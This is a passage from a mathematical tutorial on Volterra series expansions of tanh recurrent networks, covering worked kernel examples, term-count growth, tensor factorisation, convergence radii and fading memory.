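There is one tree for each value of m. Three inputs that combined m steps ago have gone through i − m, j − m and l − m steps separately and then m steps together, so the exponents add up to i + j + l − 2m.

Take w = 0.5, with an input of 0.4 at the previous step and another 0.4 now. The linear terms give 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.600. Four products of three inputs then contribute:

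| Product | Total coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x_t³ | −0.333 | −0.021 |
| x_t² x_{t-1} | −0.500 | −0.032 |
| x_t x_{t-1}² | −0.250 | −0.016 |
| x_{t-1}³ | −0.208 | −0.013 |

The third-order terms add up to −0.083, so the third-order approximation is 0.517. The exact state, tanh(0.5 tanh(0.4) + 0.4), is 0.530. The third-order correction reduces the error from 0.070 to 0.013, and including the fifth-order terms gives 0.532.

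The last coefficient in the table is the sum of two terms. The smaller, −0.042, comes from the current pass through tanh. The input x_{t-1} reaches this pass scaled by 0.5, so its cube is scaled by an eighth, which is then multiplied by the −1/3 in the cubic term of tanh. The larger, −0.167, comes from the previous pass, which had already flattened x_{t-1}. The recurrence multiplies that cubic correction by 0.5, rather than by 0.5 cubed.

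The two mixed products describe the interaction between the inputs and together contribute −0.048. The true interaction, the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects, is −0.038. The truncated series is within 3% of the exact state but overstates the interaction by 27%. Adding the fifth-order terms gives an interaction of −0.036, about 6% too small in magnitude. A series can therefore match the output closely without matching the individual interactions equally well.

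The approximation fails for larger inputs. In the earlier two-step example, with w = 0.8 and two inputs of 1, the third-order approximation gives −0.411, while the exact state is 0.923.

### The same recurrence with a bias

Now keep w = 0.5 but add a bias that moves the resting pre-activation to 0.5. The resting state is h* = tanh(0.5) = 0.462, so the bias must be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.269. From the earlier table of Taylor coefficients, c_1 = 0.786, c_2 = −0.363 and c_3 = −0.094. The scalar version of A is wc_1 = 0.393; call it α. The first two kernels are

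k_1(i) = c_1 α^i

k_2(i, j) = c_2 α^{i+j} Σ α^{−m}, with m running from 0 to the smaller of i and j

The first few entries of the second-order kernel are:

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | −0.363 | −0.143 | −0.056 |
| i = 1 | −0.143 | −0.199 | −0.078 |
| i = 2 | −0.056 | −0.078 | −0.087 |

The entry k_2(0, 1) = −0.143 describes the interaction between the present input and the previous one. The total coefficient of their product is twice that, −0.286. If both inputs are 0.1 above their resting value, the state is 0.0029 lower than adding their separate effects would predict (0.0028 by exact calculation). If one input is 0.1 above and the other 0.1 below, it is about 0.0029 higher.

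The kernel value k_2(0, 1) is negative because tanh flattens away from zero. A positive input at the previous step raises the state, which moves the next pre-activation to a flatter part of the curve, where a new input has less effect. At rest, the state rises by 0.786 per unit of present input. After an input deviation of 0.1 at the previous step, the second-order kernel lowers this rate by 0.029, to about 0.76. With a bias of −0.269, the network would rest on the other side of the curve, where a positive input would move it towards the steepest part, and k_2(0, 1) would be +0.143.

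The Taylor property provides a check. When both states equal 0.462 and w = 0.5, the interaction formula from the two-step example, −2w h_2(1 − h_2²)(1 − h_1²), equals −0.286. Dividing by 2! gives −0.143.

For two deviations of 0.4, the successive approximations to the state are:

| Terms included | State |
|---|---|
| First order | 0.900 |
| Up to second order | 0.765 |
| Up to third order | 0.758 |
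| Up to fourth order | 0.779 |
| Exact | 0.773 |

Adding the second-order terms removes most of the error. Adding the third-order terms makes the approximation slightly worse, because the fourth-order terms, which sum to +0.021, are still missing. Near this operating point, the third-order coefficient of tanh is small but the fourth-order one is not (c_4 = 0.165), so adding one more order does not guarantee a better approximation.

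In this example, the tree in the diagram contributes 4c_2²wα² = 0.041 to the coefficient of v_t v_{t-2} v_{t-3}. The tree in which the two older inputs meet one step later contributes 0.016, and the tree with a single D_3 node contributes −0.005, for a total of 0.052. Without a bias, D_2 would be zero in an expansion around zero, so only the D_3 tree would exist. Besides the second-order kernel, a bias therefore adds third-order interactions built from two pairwise ones, which here outweigh the direct three-way interaction and make the coefficient positive.

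### A noisy network in continuous time

The same order-by-order method works for networks that never settle at a fixed point because noise keeps moving them. Lim (2021), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, derives a Volterra series for such a network. Its state follows the equation

dh = [−Γh + φ(Wh + b) + C x(t)] dt + σ dB

where φ is a curve such as tanh, Γ makes the state decay, C feeds in the input x(t), and σ dB is random noise. The output is the average of some function f of the state over all possible courses of the noise.

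Lim expands the probability density of the state instead of the state itself. Let ρ be this density, and let ε be the size of the input. The density obeys a linear differential equation, even though the state doesn't. Writing ρ = ρ_0 + ερ_1 + ε²ρ_2 + … and matching powers gives, for each n ≥ 1,

∂ρ_n/∂t = L_0 ρ_n + L_1(t) ρ_{n−1}

Here L_0 is the operator that evolves the density without input, and L_1(t) is the change the input makes to that operator. As in the tanh recurrence, every order obeys the same undriven equation plus a source term built from lower orders. But because the density equation is linear, the source term contains only the order immediately below, with no products of lower orders. The unknown is now a function over the whole state space, rather than the single vector of the recurrence.

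Solving the equations in turn gives a series in triangular form. In the order-n term, the input acts at n successive moments and the network runs as if it had no input between them, so the kernels depend only on the undriven network. Lim shows that the kernels are correlation functions. Each is an average, over the undriven network's random motion, of the output function multiplied by a quantity that depends on the states at the n earlier moments.

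If the undriven network has settled into a steady distribution with density ρ, the first-order kernel at lag τ is the correlation between f at the later time and the slope of −log ρ at the state τ earlier. For one linear unit with decay rate γ and f(h) = h, the steady distribution is Gaussian, and this slope is h divided by the variance. The kernel is then the correlation of the state with its own past, e^{−γτ}, which is also how the effect of a brief input fades. One could therefore estimate the kernel by observing the unit's fluctuations, without giving it an input. Physicists call this link between spontaneous fluctuations and responses a fluctuation-dissipation relation, and Lim extends it to every order. The relation may be hard to use in a large nonlinear network, because it requires estimating the density in many dimensions.

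Lim proves that the series converges to the output over a fixed time span and is unique, under assumptions that the paper itself describes as rather restrictive:

- The input is small enough at every moment.
- The curve φ and the output function f are analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point.
- The noise affects every direction of the state space, and without the other terms Γ would make the state decay to zero.
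- The driven and undriven networks start from the same distribution.
- The state stays within a bounded region.

The last assumption fits poorly with the noise, which can push the state past any fixed bound, though it rarely does. This probably matters little for tanh, because the assumption is meant to keep φ, f and their derivatives bounded, and each derivative of tanh is bounded on the whole real line.

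The input enters this equation additively, outside the function φ, which simplifies the kernels. In continuous time, additive input gives kernels that are ordinary functions. If a system instead squares its input before storing it, the second-order kernel is a delta function that is zero except where the two lags are equal. Boyd and colleagues extend their definition of a kernel to include such cases. In discrete time the problem doesn't arise, because the entries with equal lags are ordinary numbers.

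Lim also derives the standard tanh recurrence from the noisy equation by adding state variables that hold the input and then advancing time in steps of length 1. Such large steps generally approximate the continuous equation poorly, so its kernels do not carry over unchanged to the recurrence. The two expansions also have different centres. The matrix A = D_1 W contains the slope of tanh at a single operating point, whereas the first kernel of a noisy network reflects the slopes at all the states it visits on its own.

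## Why the number of terms grows so fast

Each order of the expansion takes one line to write as a recurrence, but can take billions of terms to write as a sum over past inputs. The number of terms depends on whether one counts unmerged products, distinct monomials (products of inputs such as x_t² x_{t-1}) or tree diagrams, which grow in number at very different rates. The same monomial can appear many times when one multiplies out the powers, and its coefficient can be the sum of contributions from many trees.

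### Products before merging

Take the scalar recurrence without a bias, start it from zero, and replace tanh with its cubic, u − u³/3, at every step. Let M_t be the number of products in h_t if one multiplies everything out and never combines like terms. The pre-activation w h_{t-1} + x_t then has M_{t-1} + 1 terms. The linear part of the cubic copies them. The cube picks one term from each of three identical brackets, which it can do in (M_{t-1} + 1)³ ways. So

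M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1) + (M_{t-1} + 1)³

With M_0 = 0, this gives 2, 30, 29,822 and about 2.65 × 10^13 products after one to four steps. Each step roughly cubes the count, so a fifth would bring it to about 2 × 10^40. The polynomial's highest order triples with each step, reaching 3^t after t steps.

Most of these products are duplicates. A polynomial of degree N in d variables has at most C(N + d, d) distinct monomials, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This standard formula appears in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016). After three steps there are three inputs and the degree is 27, so merging duplicates leaves at most C(30, 3) = 4,060 monomials.

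| Steps | Highest order | Products before merging | Upper bound after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 55 |
| 3 | 27 | 29,822 | 4,060 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.65 × 10^13 | 2,024,785 |

The bound is loose because it allows even orders, which cannot occur without a bias, and terms such as x_3^27, even though x_3 has passed through only one cubic and can't have an exponent above 3. Listing the exponents that do occur gives 12 monomials after two steps and 125 after three. None of these monomials cancels, because all the contributions to a given monomial have the same sign.

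Of those 125 monomials, only the three linear and ten cubic ones have the same coefficients as in the true Volterra series. The other 112 have order five or higher, and their coefficients are all too small in magnitude because they lack the contributions from the fifth and higher powers of the tanh series. Truncating tanh at its cubic term is therefore a poor way to truncate the Volterra series at third order. The order-by-order derivation avoids the extra terms by discarding everything above the chosen order at each step.

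### Distinct monomials at a fixed order

An order-n monomial over L lags is a choice of n lags, where repeats are allowed and sequence doesn't matter. There are C(L + n − 1, n) such choices, or L(L + 1)(L + 2)/6 for third order. If the input is a vector, each coordinate at each lag is a separate variable, so 64 coordinates over 100 lags make 6,400 variables.

| Order | Scalar input, 100 lags | 64 input coordinates, 100 lags |
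|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 2.0 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 171,700 | 4.4 × 10^10 |

These are the counts for one output. At four bytes per coefficient, the last entry would take up about 175 gigabytes.

At a fixed order, the number of terms grows polynomially with sequence length, with the order as the exponent. Doubling the number of lags from 100 to 200 doubles the linear terms and multiplies the cubic ones by almost 8. Raising the order increases the number of terms even faster. A scalar input with 100 lags already has about 92 million fifth-order monomials.

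Engineers often call this exponential growth, meaning exponential in the order. *Tensor Network alternating linear scheme for MIMO Volterra system identification* (Batselier, Chen and Wong, 2016) gives the size of an order-d kernel as (pM)^d for p inputs and M lags. This counts different orderings of the same product separately, so the third-order kernel over 100 lags has a million entries instead of 171,700 distinct products. In *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma* (2020), Roheda and Krim use a similar count for filters that process small blocks of video, and judge orders above three impractical. A block of 5 × 5 pixels over two frames has 50 inputs, so its kernel has 125,000 entries at third order and 6.25 million at fourth.

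### Tree diagrams

The number of trees depends first on how many shapes are possible. Sequence *A000669* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the number of shapes for one to seven inputs as 1, 1, 2, 5, 12, 33 and 90. When there are many inputs, each additional one multiplies the number of shapes by about 3.56. The two third-order shapes are the ones described earlier, a single D_3 node or two D_2 nodes. The five fourth-order shapes match the products in the fourth-order equation.

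These numbers are for interchangeable inputs. If the inputs are all different, it also matters which input goes where, and there are 1, 1, 4, 26, 236 and 2,752 trees for one to six inputs (OEIS *A000311*). A network without a bias has far fewer trees because its nodes can only join an odd number of branches. For five different inputs, it has 11 instead of 236.

In a recurrence, every node also has a time step. Take three scalar inputs at lags i < j < l, and treat drawings that differ only by swapped branches as one tree. A D_3 node can sit at any of the i + 1 steps since the most recent input arrived. With two D_2 nodes, any pair of inputs can meet first, and their product can meet the third input at any later step. Adding up the possibilities gives

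(i + 1)(j + i/2 + 1)

trees for a single monomial. For lags 0, 2 and 3 this is 3, the same three trees whose contributions made up the coefficient of v_t v_{t-2} v_{t-3} in the example with a bias. For lags 10, 20 and 30 it is 286, of which 11 have a D_3 node and 275 have two D_2 nodes.

The number of trees grows further with many hidden units, because each node can be in any unit. In a network of 64 units with a linear output layer, the same three inputs at lags 10, 20 and 30 have about 1.1 million trees, whose contributions add up to one coefficient. This count still treats each power of A as a single factor and doesn't count the separate routes through it.

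### Powers of sums

All this growth comes from raising sums to powers. The square of a sum of 100 inputs contains 100 squares and 4,950 cross products, one for each pair of inputs, whether or not that pair's interaction matters. The recurrence then feeds these cross products into the next pre-activation along with a new input, and raising that sum to a power multiplies all the terms together again.

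A linear recurrence has no such step, so 100 lags give only 100 terms.

Many paths produce many terms only if the terms can't be combined. In a linear residual network, each block multiplies its input by a matrix and adds the result to that input. A path can go through each block or skip it, so L blocks have 2^L paths, and thirty blocks have about a billion. The small transformer's 169 paths came from a similar choice, between skipping and choosing a head. But each path through the linear network just multiplies the network's input by a fixed matrix, so all the paths add up to a single matrix. Products of different inputs can't be combined in this way.

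The same growth occurs in feedforward networks. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) studies networks whose units raise their input to the power r. With k layers of weights and a power between consecutive layers, the output is a polynomial of degree r^(k−1). An unrolled recurrent network is also a deep network, but it uses the same weights at every time step (*Lecture notes*, 2026). Lim notes that feeding one truncated Volterra series into another increases the number of nonlinear terms.

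A single high-order filter needs too many parameters, so Roheda and Krim apply second-order filters one after another. Each filter adds only its own parameters but doubles the order, so the eight layers in their experiments can produce products of up to 256 inputs. (Their formula gives higher orders from the third filter on, but squaring a fourth-order polynomial gives order 8, not 16.) A recurrence uses the same parameters at every step, so it can raise the order without adding any.

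### One set of weights

The coefficients are therefore highly redundant. A tanh network with 64 input coordinates and 64 hidden units has 8,256 weights and biases, which determine all 4.4 × 10^10 cubic coefficients of each unit over 100 lags. For each unit, that is more than five million coefficients per parameter. In the scalar recurrence without a bias, the number w determines all 171,700 cubic coefficients.

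So the coefficients cannot vary independently. Kileel and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden units that square what they receive, and three outputs. Each output is a quadratic polynomial with three coefficients, so there are nine in total. But all three outputs are weighted sums of the same two squares, so at least one is a combination of the others, and the 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients must have determinant zero. The possible coefficients therefore form an eight-dimensional set within a nine-dimensional space, even though the network has ten weights. Two of those weights are redundant because scaling up a hidden unit's input weights and scaling down its output weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged.

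*The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (2025) recommends this dimension as a sharper measure of a polynomial network's capacity than its number of parameters. The dimension can never exceed the number of parameters, so the set of kernels that the tanh network above can produce, to any order and over any number of lags, has at most 8,256 dimensions.

The redundancy can be very large when a network multiplies by the same weights at every step. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) studies a recurrence whose only nonlinearity is the multiplication of its state by the current input. Its output on a sequence of ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 can take 20^10, or about 10^13, different values. A network with ten hidden units computes all of them from a table of 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 numbers, a starting vector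 and an output vector.

For the tanh recurrence one can write the compact form down explicitly. Unrolling the third-order equation of the scalar network without a bias gives

h_t^{(3)} = −(1/3) Σ w^m (h_{t-m}^{(1)})³

where m runs over past steps. This is one cube per step, so 100 cubes replace 171,700 monomials. In the earlier example with w = 0.5 and two inputs of 0.4, the first-order states are 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is −(0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.4³)/3 = −0.083, which matches the total of the four separate products.

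A network with 64 units needs one cube of a weighted sum of inputs per unit and step, or 6,400 cubes, to represent the 4.4 × 10^10 cubic monomials of an output. By contrast, almost every cubic polynomial in 6,400 variables with no lower-order terms needs at least 6.8 million cubes, by a theorem of Alexander and Hirschowitz that Kileel and colleagues apply to networks with one hidden layer. With a bias, the trees with two D_2 nodes add about 20 million pieces, which is still some 2,000 times fewer than the monomials. Each piece is one weighted sum of inputs multiplied by the square of another.

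Computing the third-order terms this way takes little computation, but it helps less when we want to interpret them. Each cube is the contribution of one hidden unit at one time step, and it mixes all the inputs that had arrived by then. To find the interaction between three particular inputs, we have to add up contributions from many cubes. The form is compact because it follows the structure of the network, which the expansion was supposed to explain.

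### Symmetry, decay and sparsity

Some savings shorten the list of monomials itself. Symmetry reduces the number of distinct coefficients in an order-n kernel by a factor of at most n!, which comes to 5.8 for a third-order kernel over 100 lags. *KVNN* points out that the number of coefficients stays polynomially large even with this reduction.

Memory decay can eliminate many more terms. In the scalar example with a bias, the effect of an input shrinks by a factor of α = 0.393 per step and falls below 1% of its initial size after five steps. Keeping only five lags leaves 35 cubic monomials. If α is 0.95, the effect takes 90 steps to fall below 1%, and keeping 90 lags leaves 125,580 cubic monomials. Decay therefore helps least with long-memory networks, which are often the ones whose memory we want to understand.

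One can also assume that most coefficients are negligible and look for the few that matter. Kilic and Batselier (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Tensor Network for Regularized Volterra System Identification*, mention an earlier method that does this for a communication system, but caution that the assumption is specific to that system. The coefficients of a tanh network aren't automatically sparse. With no bias and nonzero w, every entry of the scalar third-order kernel is nonzero. A short list of terms would require dropping small coefficients, and many small coefficients can add up to a large effect.

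### Low-rank factorisation

A kernel with several lags is a tensor, meaning a table with several indices. One can approximate it by a sum of simple pieces in which each entry is a product of one number per index. For a third-order kernel this is

k_3(i, j, l) ≈ Σ f_r(i) g_r(j) q_r(l), with r running from 1 to R

The rank of the tensor is the smallest number of pieces, R, that reproduces it exactly. With 100 lags, each piece is specified by 300 numbers. Each piece contributes a product of three weighted sums of past inputs to the output, so a low-rank kernel replaces a long list of monomials with a few such products.

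The second-order kernel of the scalar network with a bias shows when this works. It is a sum of such pieces, one for each number of steps m since the two inputs combined. Each piece is a copy of the one before it, shifted by one lag and multiplied by α. Keeping only the first R pieces gives a relative error in the kernel (the root of the summed squares) of α^R over an unlimited range of lags. With α = 0.393, five pieces bring the error below 1%. With α = 0.95, it takes 90, although a better choice of pieces would need fewer. Here the low rank comes from the decay of memory, so the two savings partly overlap.

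Kilic and Batselier tested a factorisation of this kind on measurements from a pair of water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the model predicts the lower tank's water level from the pump signal. They used 100 lags and orders up to three. Adding a constant to the inputs lets a single table cover all the orders. This table has 101³ = 1,030,301 entries, of which 176,851 are distinct. Their method started with 20 pieces and removed those that the data did not support. Over ten random starts, it kept an average of 2.5 pieces, or about 760 numbers.

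The new method's root-mean-square prediction error was 0.51, compared with 0.66 for an earlier tensor method with a fixed rank of 48. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning how strongly to suppress each lag, because without this the new method's error was 0.69. Two methods that assume exponentially decaying kernels had errors of 0.54 and 0.48. The first took about 6.5 hours and the second about two minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the new method, but their times come from other papers and probably from other computers. The low rank shows that a simple kernel predicts the tanks fairly well, but it is only weak evidence that their true kernel is simple, because the dataset has only 1,024 samples, far fewer than the number of distinct coefficients.

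Some published savings look larger than they are because they are measured against the full table rather than its distinct entries. Batselier and colleagues use a tensor train, in which every entry is a product of small matrices, one per index. In an artificial test with seven lags and orders up to ten, the table has 1.07 billion entries, while their tensor train of rank 8 needs about 4,200 numbers. But only 19,448 of the entries are distinct, so symmetry accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and the tensor train reduces the count by a further factor of less than 5. The test was also easy, because each kernel was constructed as a product of one factor per lag.

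Factorisation can also reduce accuracy. Roheda and Krim approximated each second-order kernel in their video network by seven pieces. This reduced the network's parameters from 4.6 million to 3.7 million, but its accuracy at recognising actions in a standard set of videos fell from 58.7% to 53.8%.

In some systems the pieces correspond to actual components. Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021), in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, study systems of parallel branches, each with a linear filter, a nonlinear function and another linear filter. From the slopes of the Volterra polynomial at chosen inputs, they recover a tensor whose rank equals the number of branches and whose factors give the filters. They do this partly because they think a list of Volterra coefficients gives no intuitive understanding of how a system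 works inside. A tanh network feeds its units' outputs back into one another, so its pieces may not separate as neatly.

Even tensor trains are difficult to fit when there are many inputs. Khoshnan, Petritsch and Bagley (2025), in *Efficient Approximation of Volterra Series for High-Dimensional Systems*, note that the size of a tensor train grows only linearly with the order, but the time a standard algorithm takes to fit one grows with the sixth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs would take 64 times as long. (If the network's weights are known, one can compute its kernels without fitting anything.) They propose fitting many small models, each on a few of the inputs, and averaging their predictions. The average contains no product of inputs that never appear in the same small model. When the inputs missing from a model are correlated with those it includes, fitting adjusts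 its coefficients to compensate. This improves the predictions, but a coefficient may then partly describe the effect of an input that the model never received.

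## When the series converges, and which recurrences it cannot describe

Keeping more terms of a Volterra series helps only if their sum approaches the network's true state. For a tanh recurrence, whether it does depends on how large the inputs are and how long they affect the state, and the inputs can have to be very small. Other recurrences keep an input indefinitely, and no finite Volterra series can approximate them on sequences of every length.

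### The gain bound theorem

Boyd and colleagues measure the size of each kernel by a single number. In discrete time, this number, ‖k_n‖, is the sum of the absolute values of k_n(i_1, …, i_n) over all lags. If no input deviation exceeds r in size, a product of n of them cannot exceed rⁿ, so the order-n terms add up to at most ‖k_n‖ rⁿ. The gain bound function is the sum of these limits:

f(r) = ‖k_1‖ r + ‖k_2‖ r² + ‖k_3‖ r³ + …

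Let R be the radius of convergence of this ordinary power series. By the gain bound theorem, if all input deviations are at most r and r is below R, then the Volterra series converges and the state stays within f(r) of its resting value. Truncating the series after order N causes an error of at most

‖k_{N+1}‖ r^{N+1} + ‖k_{N+2}‖ r^{N+2} + …

This bound holds at every time step, however long the sequence. Boyd and colleagues work in continuous time, where integrals replace the sums over lags. *Bounds for discrete-time Volterra series representations* (Sandberg, 1999) gives an error bound of this kind for discrete-time systems.

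### The exact radius for a scalar recurrence

For h_t = tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t) with w between 0 and 1, one can find R exactly by feeding the recurrence imaginary numbers. Let x_t = i y_t and h_t = i g_t. Because tanh(iz) = i tan(z), the recurrence becomes

g_t = tan(w g_{t-1} + y_t)

The factors of i change only the signs of the terms. Since the tan series has no negative coefficients, the new kernel entries are the absolute values of the original ones. Feeding the new recurrence a constant input r therefore gives f(r).

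For small r, g_t climbs from zero and settles at the lowest z for which z = tan(wz + r), or

r = arctan(z) − wz

As z increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum and then falls. If r is above the maximum, the equation has no positive solution, and g_t keeps climbing until w g_{t-1} + r passes π/2, where tan has a pole. So R is the maximum. It lies where the slope 1/(1 + z²) equals w, at z = √((1 − w)/w), which gives

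R = arctan √((1 − w)/w) − √(w(1 − w))

For w = 0.5 this is π/4 − 1/2, or about 0.285. The limit is higher if the network starts from rest and has received only a few inputs:

| Steps since the start (w = 0.5) | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 |
| 2 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.351 |
| Unlimited | 0.285 |

The earlier example with two inputs of 0.4 was well inside the two-step limit. If the input stayed at 0.4, the series would still converge for the seventh state but diverge for the eighth.

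The radius also shrinks quickly as memory lengthens. It is 0.707 for w = 0.2, 0.064 for w = 0.8 and 0.008 for w = 0.95. At w = 0.95, the effect of a small input takes 90 steps to decay by 99%, which is not an especially long memory for a sequence model.

Real inputs above R also make the series diverge. With w = 0.5 and a constant input of 0.5, the state settles at 0.688, but the partial sums of the series through orders one, three, five, seven and nine are 1, 0.333, 1.267, −0.441 and 3.128.

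The network is stable at this input, as it is for every input sequence. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so if two copies of the recurrence start in different states and receive the same inputs, the gap between them shrinks by at least half at every step. The state also changes smoothly with the input. The series diverges because of how the same formula behaves at imaginary inputs of size 0.285, which the network never receives. Similarly, the poles of tanh limit where its Taylor series converges, but here feedback brings the limit much closer to zero. The series can therefore diverge even when the network is stable and not chaotic.

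Engineers often test for convergence by checking numerically whether the higher-order terms shrink (Zhu and Lang, 2020, *A new convergence analysis for the Volterra series representation of nonlinear systems*). This test can be misleading if it covers only the first few terms. With w = 0.5 and a constant input of 0.3, just above the limit for convergence, the terms shrink until about order 30 and then grow without bound.

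Inside the radius, the truncation bound can be quite useful. For w = 0.5,

f(r) = 2r + 5.33r³ + 29.9r⁵ + 219r⁷ + …

For any input sequence that stays between −0.2 and 0.2, truncating the series after third order causes an error of at most 0.014. For a constant input of 0.2, the error is about 0.007. If the inputs can range between −0.28 and 0.28, just inside the radius of convergence, the bound rises to 0.18.

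### Bounds for larger systems

The scalar calculation is exact because all contributions to a kernel entry have the same sign. With several units or a bias, contributions can cancel, which makes R harder to find. Ignoring the cancellation still gives a lower bound on R. For a network without a bias, let ω be the largest row sum of absolute values in W, and μ the same quantity for U. If ω < 1, the series converges for all inputs smaller than R(ω)/μ, where R(ω) is the scalar radius for w = ω.

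This bound can be far too strict. In a network of 64 units with random recurrent weights of standard deviation 1/16, the largest eigenvalue of W has magnitude about 0.5, so the effects of small inputs die out quickly. But the absolute row sums are around 3, so the bound does not guarantee convergence, however small the input.

Hélie and Laroche (2011), in *Computation of Convergence Bounds for Volterra Series of Linear-Analytic Single-Input Systems*, use a more refined version of this approach for continuous-time systems whose equations are analytic in the state and linear in the input. They bound the norm of each kernel using the recursion that produces the kernels, then apply the singular inversion theorem, which locates the point where the inverse of a function stops being analytic. In the scalar tanh example, the function to invert is arctan(z) − wz, and this point is where the function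 reaches its maximum. The method gives an easily computed lower bound on the radius of convergence and a bound on the truncation error.

Zhu and Lang consider such bounds too conservative and their calculation too complex. Their criterion covers discrete-time recurrences whose update is a polynomial in past outputs and inputs. They construct an equation whose solution bounds the output's frequency spectrum, then find the input size at which its positive solution disappears, much as a solution disappears when r passes the maximum of arctan(z) − wz. Their condition is also sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

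A further bound, by Cuchiero and colleagues, covers truncation in both order and lag. One part of their error bound depends only on the number of lags kept and falls to zero as more are included. The other part, for inputs up to size r and terms up to order N, is

L (r/M)^{N+1} / (1 − r/M)

where L is a limit on the size of the output for inputs up to size M. The theorem requires the system to be analytic for inputs up to M, and one has to include complex inputs in this requirement. The tanh recurrence with w = 0.5 is analytic at every real input and never exceeds 1, so real inputs alone would allow M = 10 and L = 1. The formula would then imply rapid convergence for inputs of 0.5, where the series actually diverges.

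With complex inputs included, the largest possible M is 0.285, and L is still 1. For inputs up to 0.2 and terms up to third order, the formula gives 0.81, compared with 0.014 from the gain bound. Under the contraction condition of Grigoryeva and Ortega, the effect of past inputs shrinks at each step. This makes the state depend smoothly on an infinite past, but it also does not by itself determine how large the inputs can be.

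### Fading memory

A network can have a good polynomial approximation even where its own Volterra series diverges. This requires fading memory, meaning that an input's influence on the output shrinks toward zero as the input recedes into the past. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Bernard Coleman's work on materials such as polymers, whose stress depends on their past deformation. Boyd and Chua (1985) gave fading memory the form now standard in signal processing.

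In discrete time, the definition uses a decreasing list of weights q_0, q_1, q_2, … that starts at 1 and tends to zero. A system has fading memory if, for some such list, the following holds for every bounded input sequence x and every tolerance ε > 0. There is a δ > 0 such that, for any other allowed sequence x' with

q_k |x_{t-k} − x'_{t-k}| < δ at every lag k,

the two outputs at time t differ by less than ε. Because the weights tend to zero, the two sequences may differ greatly in the distant past as long as they nearly agree in the recent past.

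The scalar tanh recurrence with w between 0 and 1 passes this test. Changing the input k steps ago by some amount changes the present state by at most w^k times that amount. With q_k = w^{k/2}, the total change is at most δ(1 + w^{1/2} + w + …) = δ/(1 − √w), which is 3.4δ for w = 0.5. A small enough δ therefore keeps the change within any given tolerance.

Bainier and colleagues give a more general test for continuous-time systems. A system has fading memory for bounded inputs if two copies of it converge when they receive the same input, and if different inputs can separate the copies only by an amount that depends on how much the inputs differ. Boyd and Chua's approximation theorem then applies to the system.

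In discrete time, that theorem covers any system with fading memory whose output depends only on present and past inputs and whose rule does not change over time. For every limit on the size of the inputs and every tolerance ε, there is a polynomial p in finitely many recent inputs such that

|h_t − p(x_t, x_{t-1}, …, x_{t-L})| < ε

at every time step and for every input sequence within the limit. Such a polynomial is a finite Volterra series. Boyd and Chua complained that earlier results of this type applied only to inputs over a finite stretch of time, whereas theirs has no such limit.

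The proof first uses fading memory to replace all sufficiently old inputs with zero, which changes the output only slightly. The resulting output is a continuous function of finitely many bounded numbers, and by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial approximates any such function as closely as desired.

This polynomial need not be a truncated Taylor series. Unlike the Volterra kernels, its coefficients are not unique and can change completely with the tolerance or the input range. For the recurrence with w = 0.5 and inputs up to 0.5, the theorem guarantees that accurate polynomial approximations exist, even though adding more terms to the Taylor series makes it less accurate.

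Consider a unit that copies its input up to size 1 and clips anything larger. Its Taylor series at zero is just x, which leaves out the clipping. Boyd and Chua note that a Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs, so this unit has no exact Volterra series. Polynomials can still approximate it closely over any bounded range, because it has no memory that could fail to fade.

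The theorem also gives no indication of the polynomial's order, number of lags or coefficient sizes. *Exponentially Fading Memory Signature* (Abi Jaber and Sotnikov, 2025) quotes Boyd and Chua's admission that "we know of no general procedure" for finding an approximation from input and output measurements alone. Knowing a network's weights provides more information, and one can always fit a polynomial to examples, but neither makes the required order small.

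An approximation's accuracy depends on which terms it uses as well as how many. Abi Jaber and Sotnikov compare two order-10 approximations of a simple noise-driven process in which the influence of the past decays exponentially. One uses repeated integrals over everything since the start and becomes very inaccurate as time passes, much like a Taylor polynomial far from its centre. The other gives older inputs exponentially less weight inside the integrals and remains accurate for as long as they ran it.

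### Recurrences that do not forget

Boyd and Chua also proved the converse, that Volterra series cannot approximate a system without fading memory arbitrarily well. Their counterexample is the peak-hold system, whose output is the largest input received so far. Śliwiński, Marconato and colleagues (2018), in *Nonlinear system modeling based on constrained Volterra series estimates*, write it in discrete time as

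y_t = max(x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, …)

Changing every input by at most 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01, so the system is continuous in the ordinary sense. But a single input of 1, followed by zeros, keeps the output at 1 forever. Once the 1 is more than L steps old, any polynomial in the present input and the last L inputs has the same value as if every input had been zero. The correct outputs in these two cases are 1 and 0, so a polynomial of any order must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

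The sharp corner in the maximum does not cause this failure. The largest of the last ten inputs has the same corner, but polynomials can approximate it on bounded inputs because, as Śliwiński and colleagues point out, continuity is enough when the memory is finite.

A tanh recurrence can also retain an input indefinitely. Take h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t). With zero input it has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. Zero is unstable because small deviations double at each step. The other two are stable, so the recurrence can store one bit. If it rests at the upper state, a single input of −2 moves it to −0.08. With zero input after that, it moves to −0.17, −0.32 and −0.57, and eventually to the lower state, where it remains. A single input of −1.8 moves it from the upper state to 0.11, and it then returns to the upper state.

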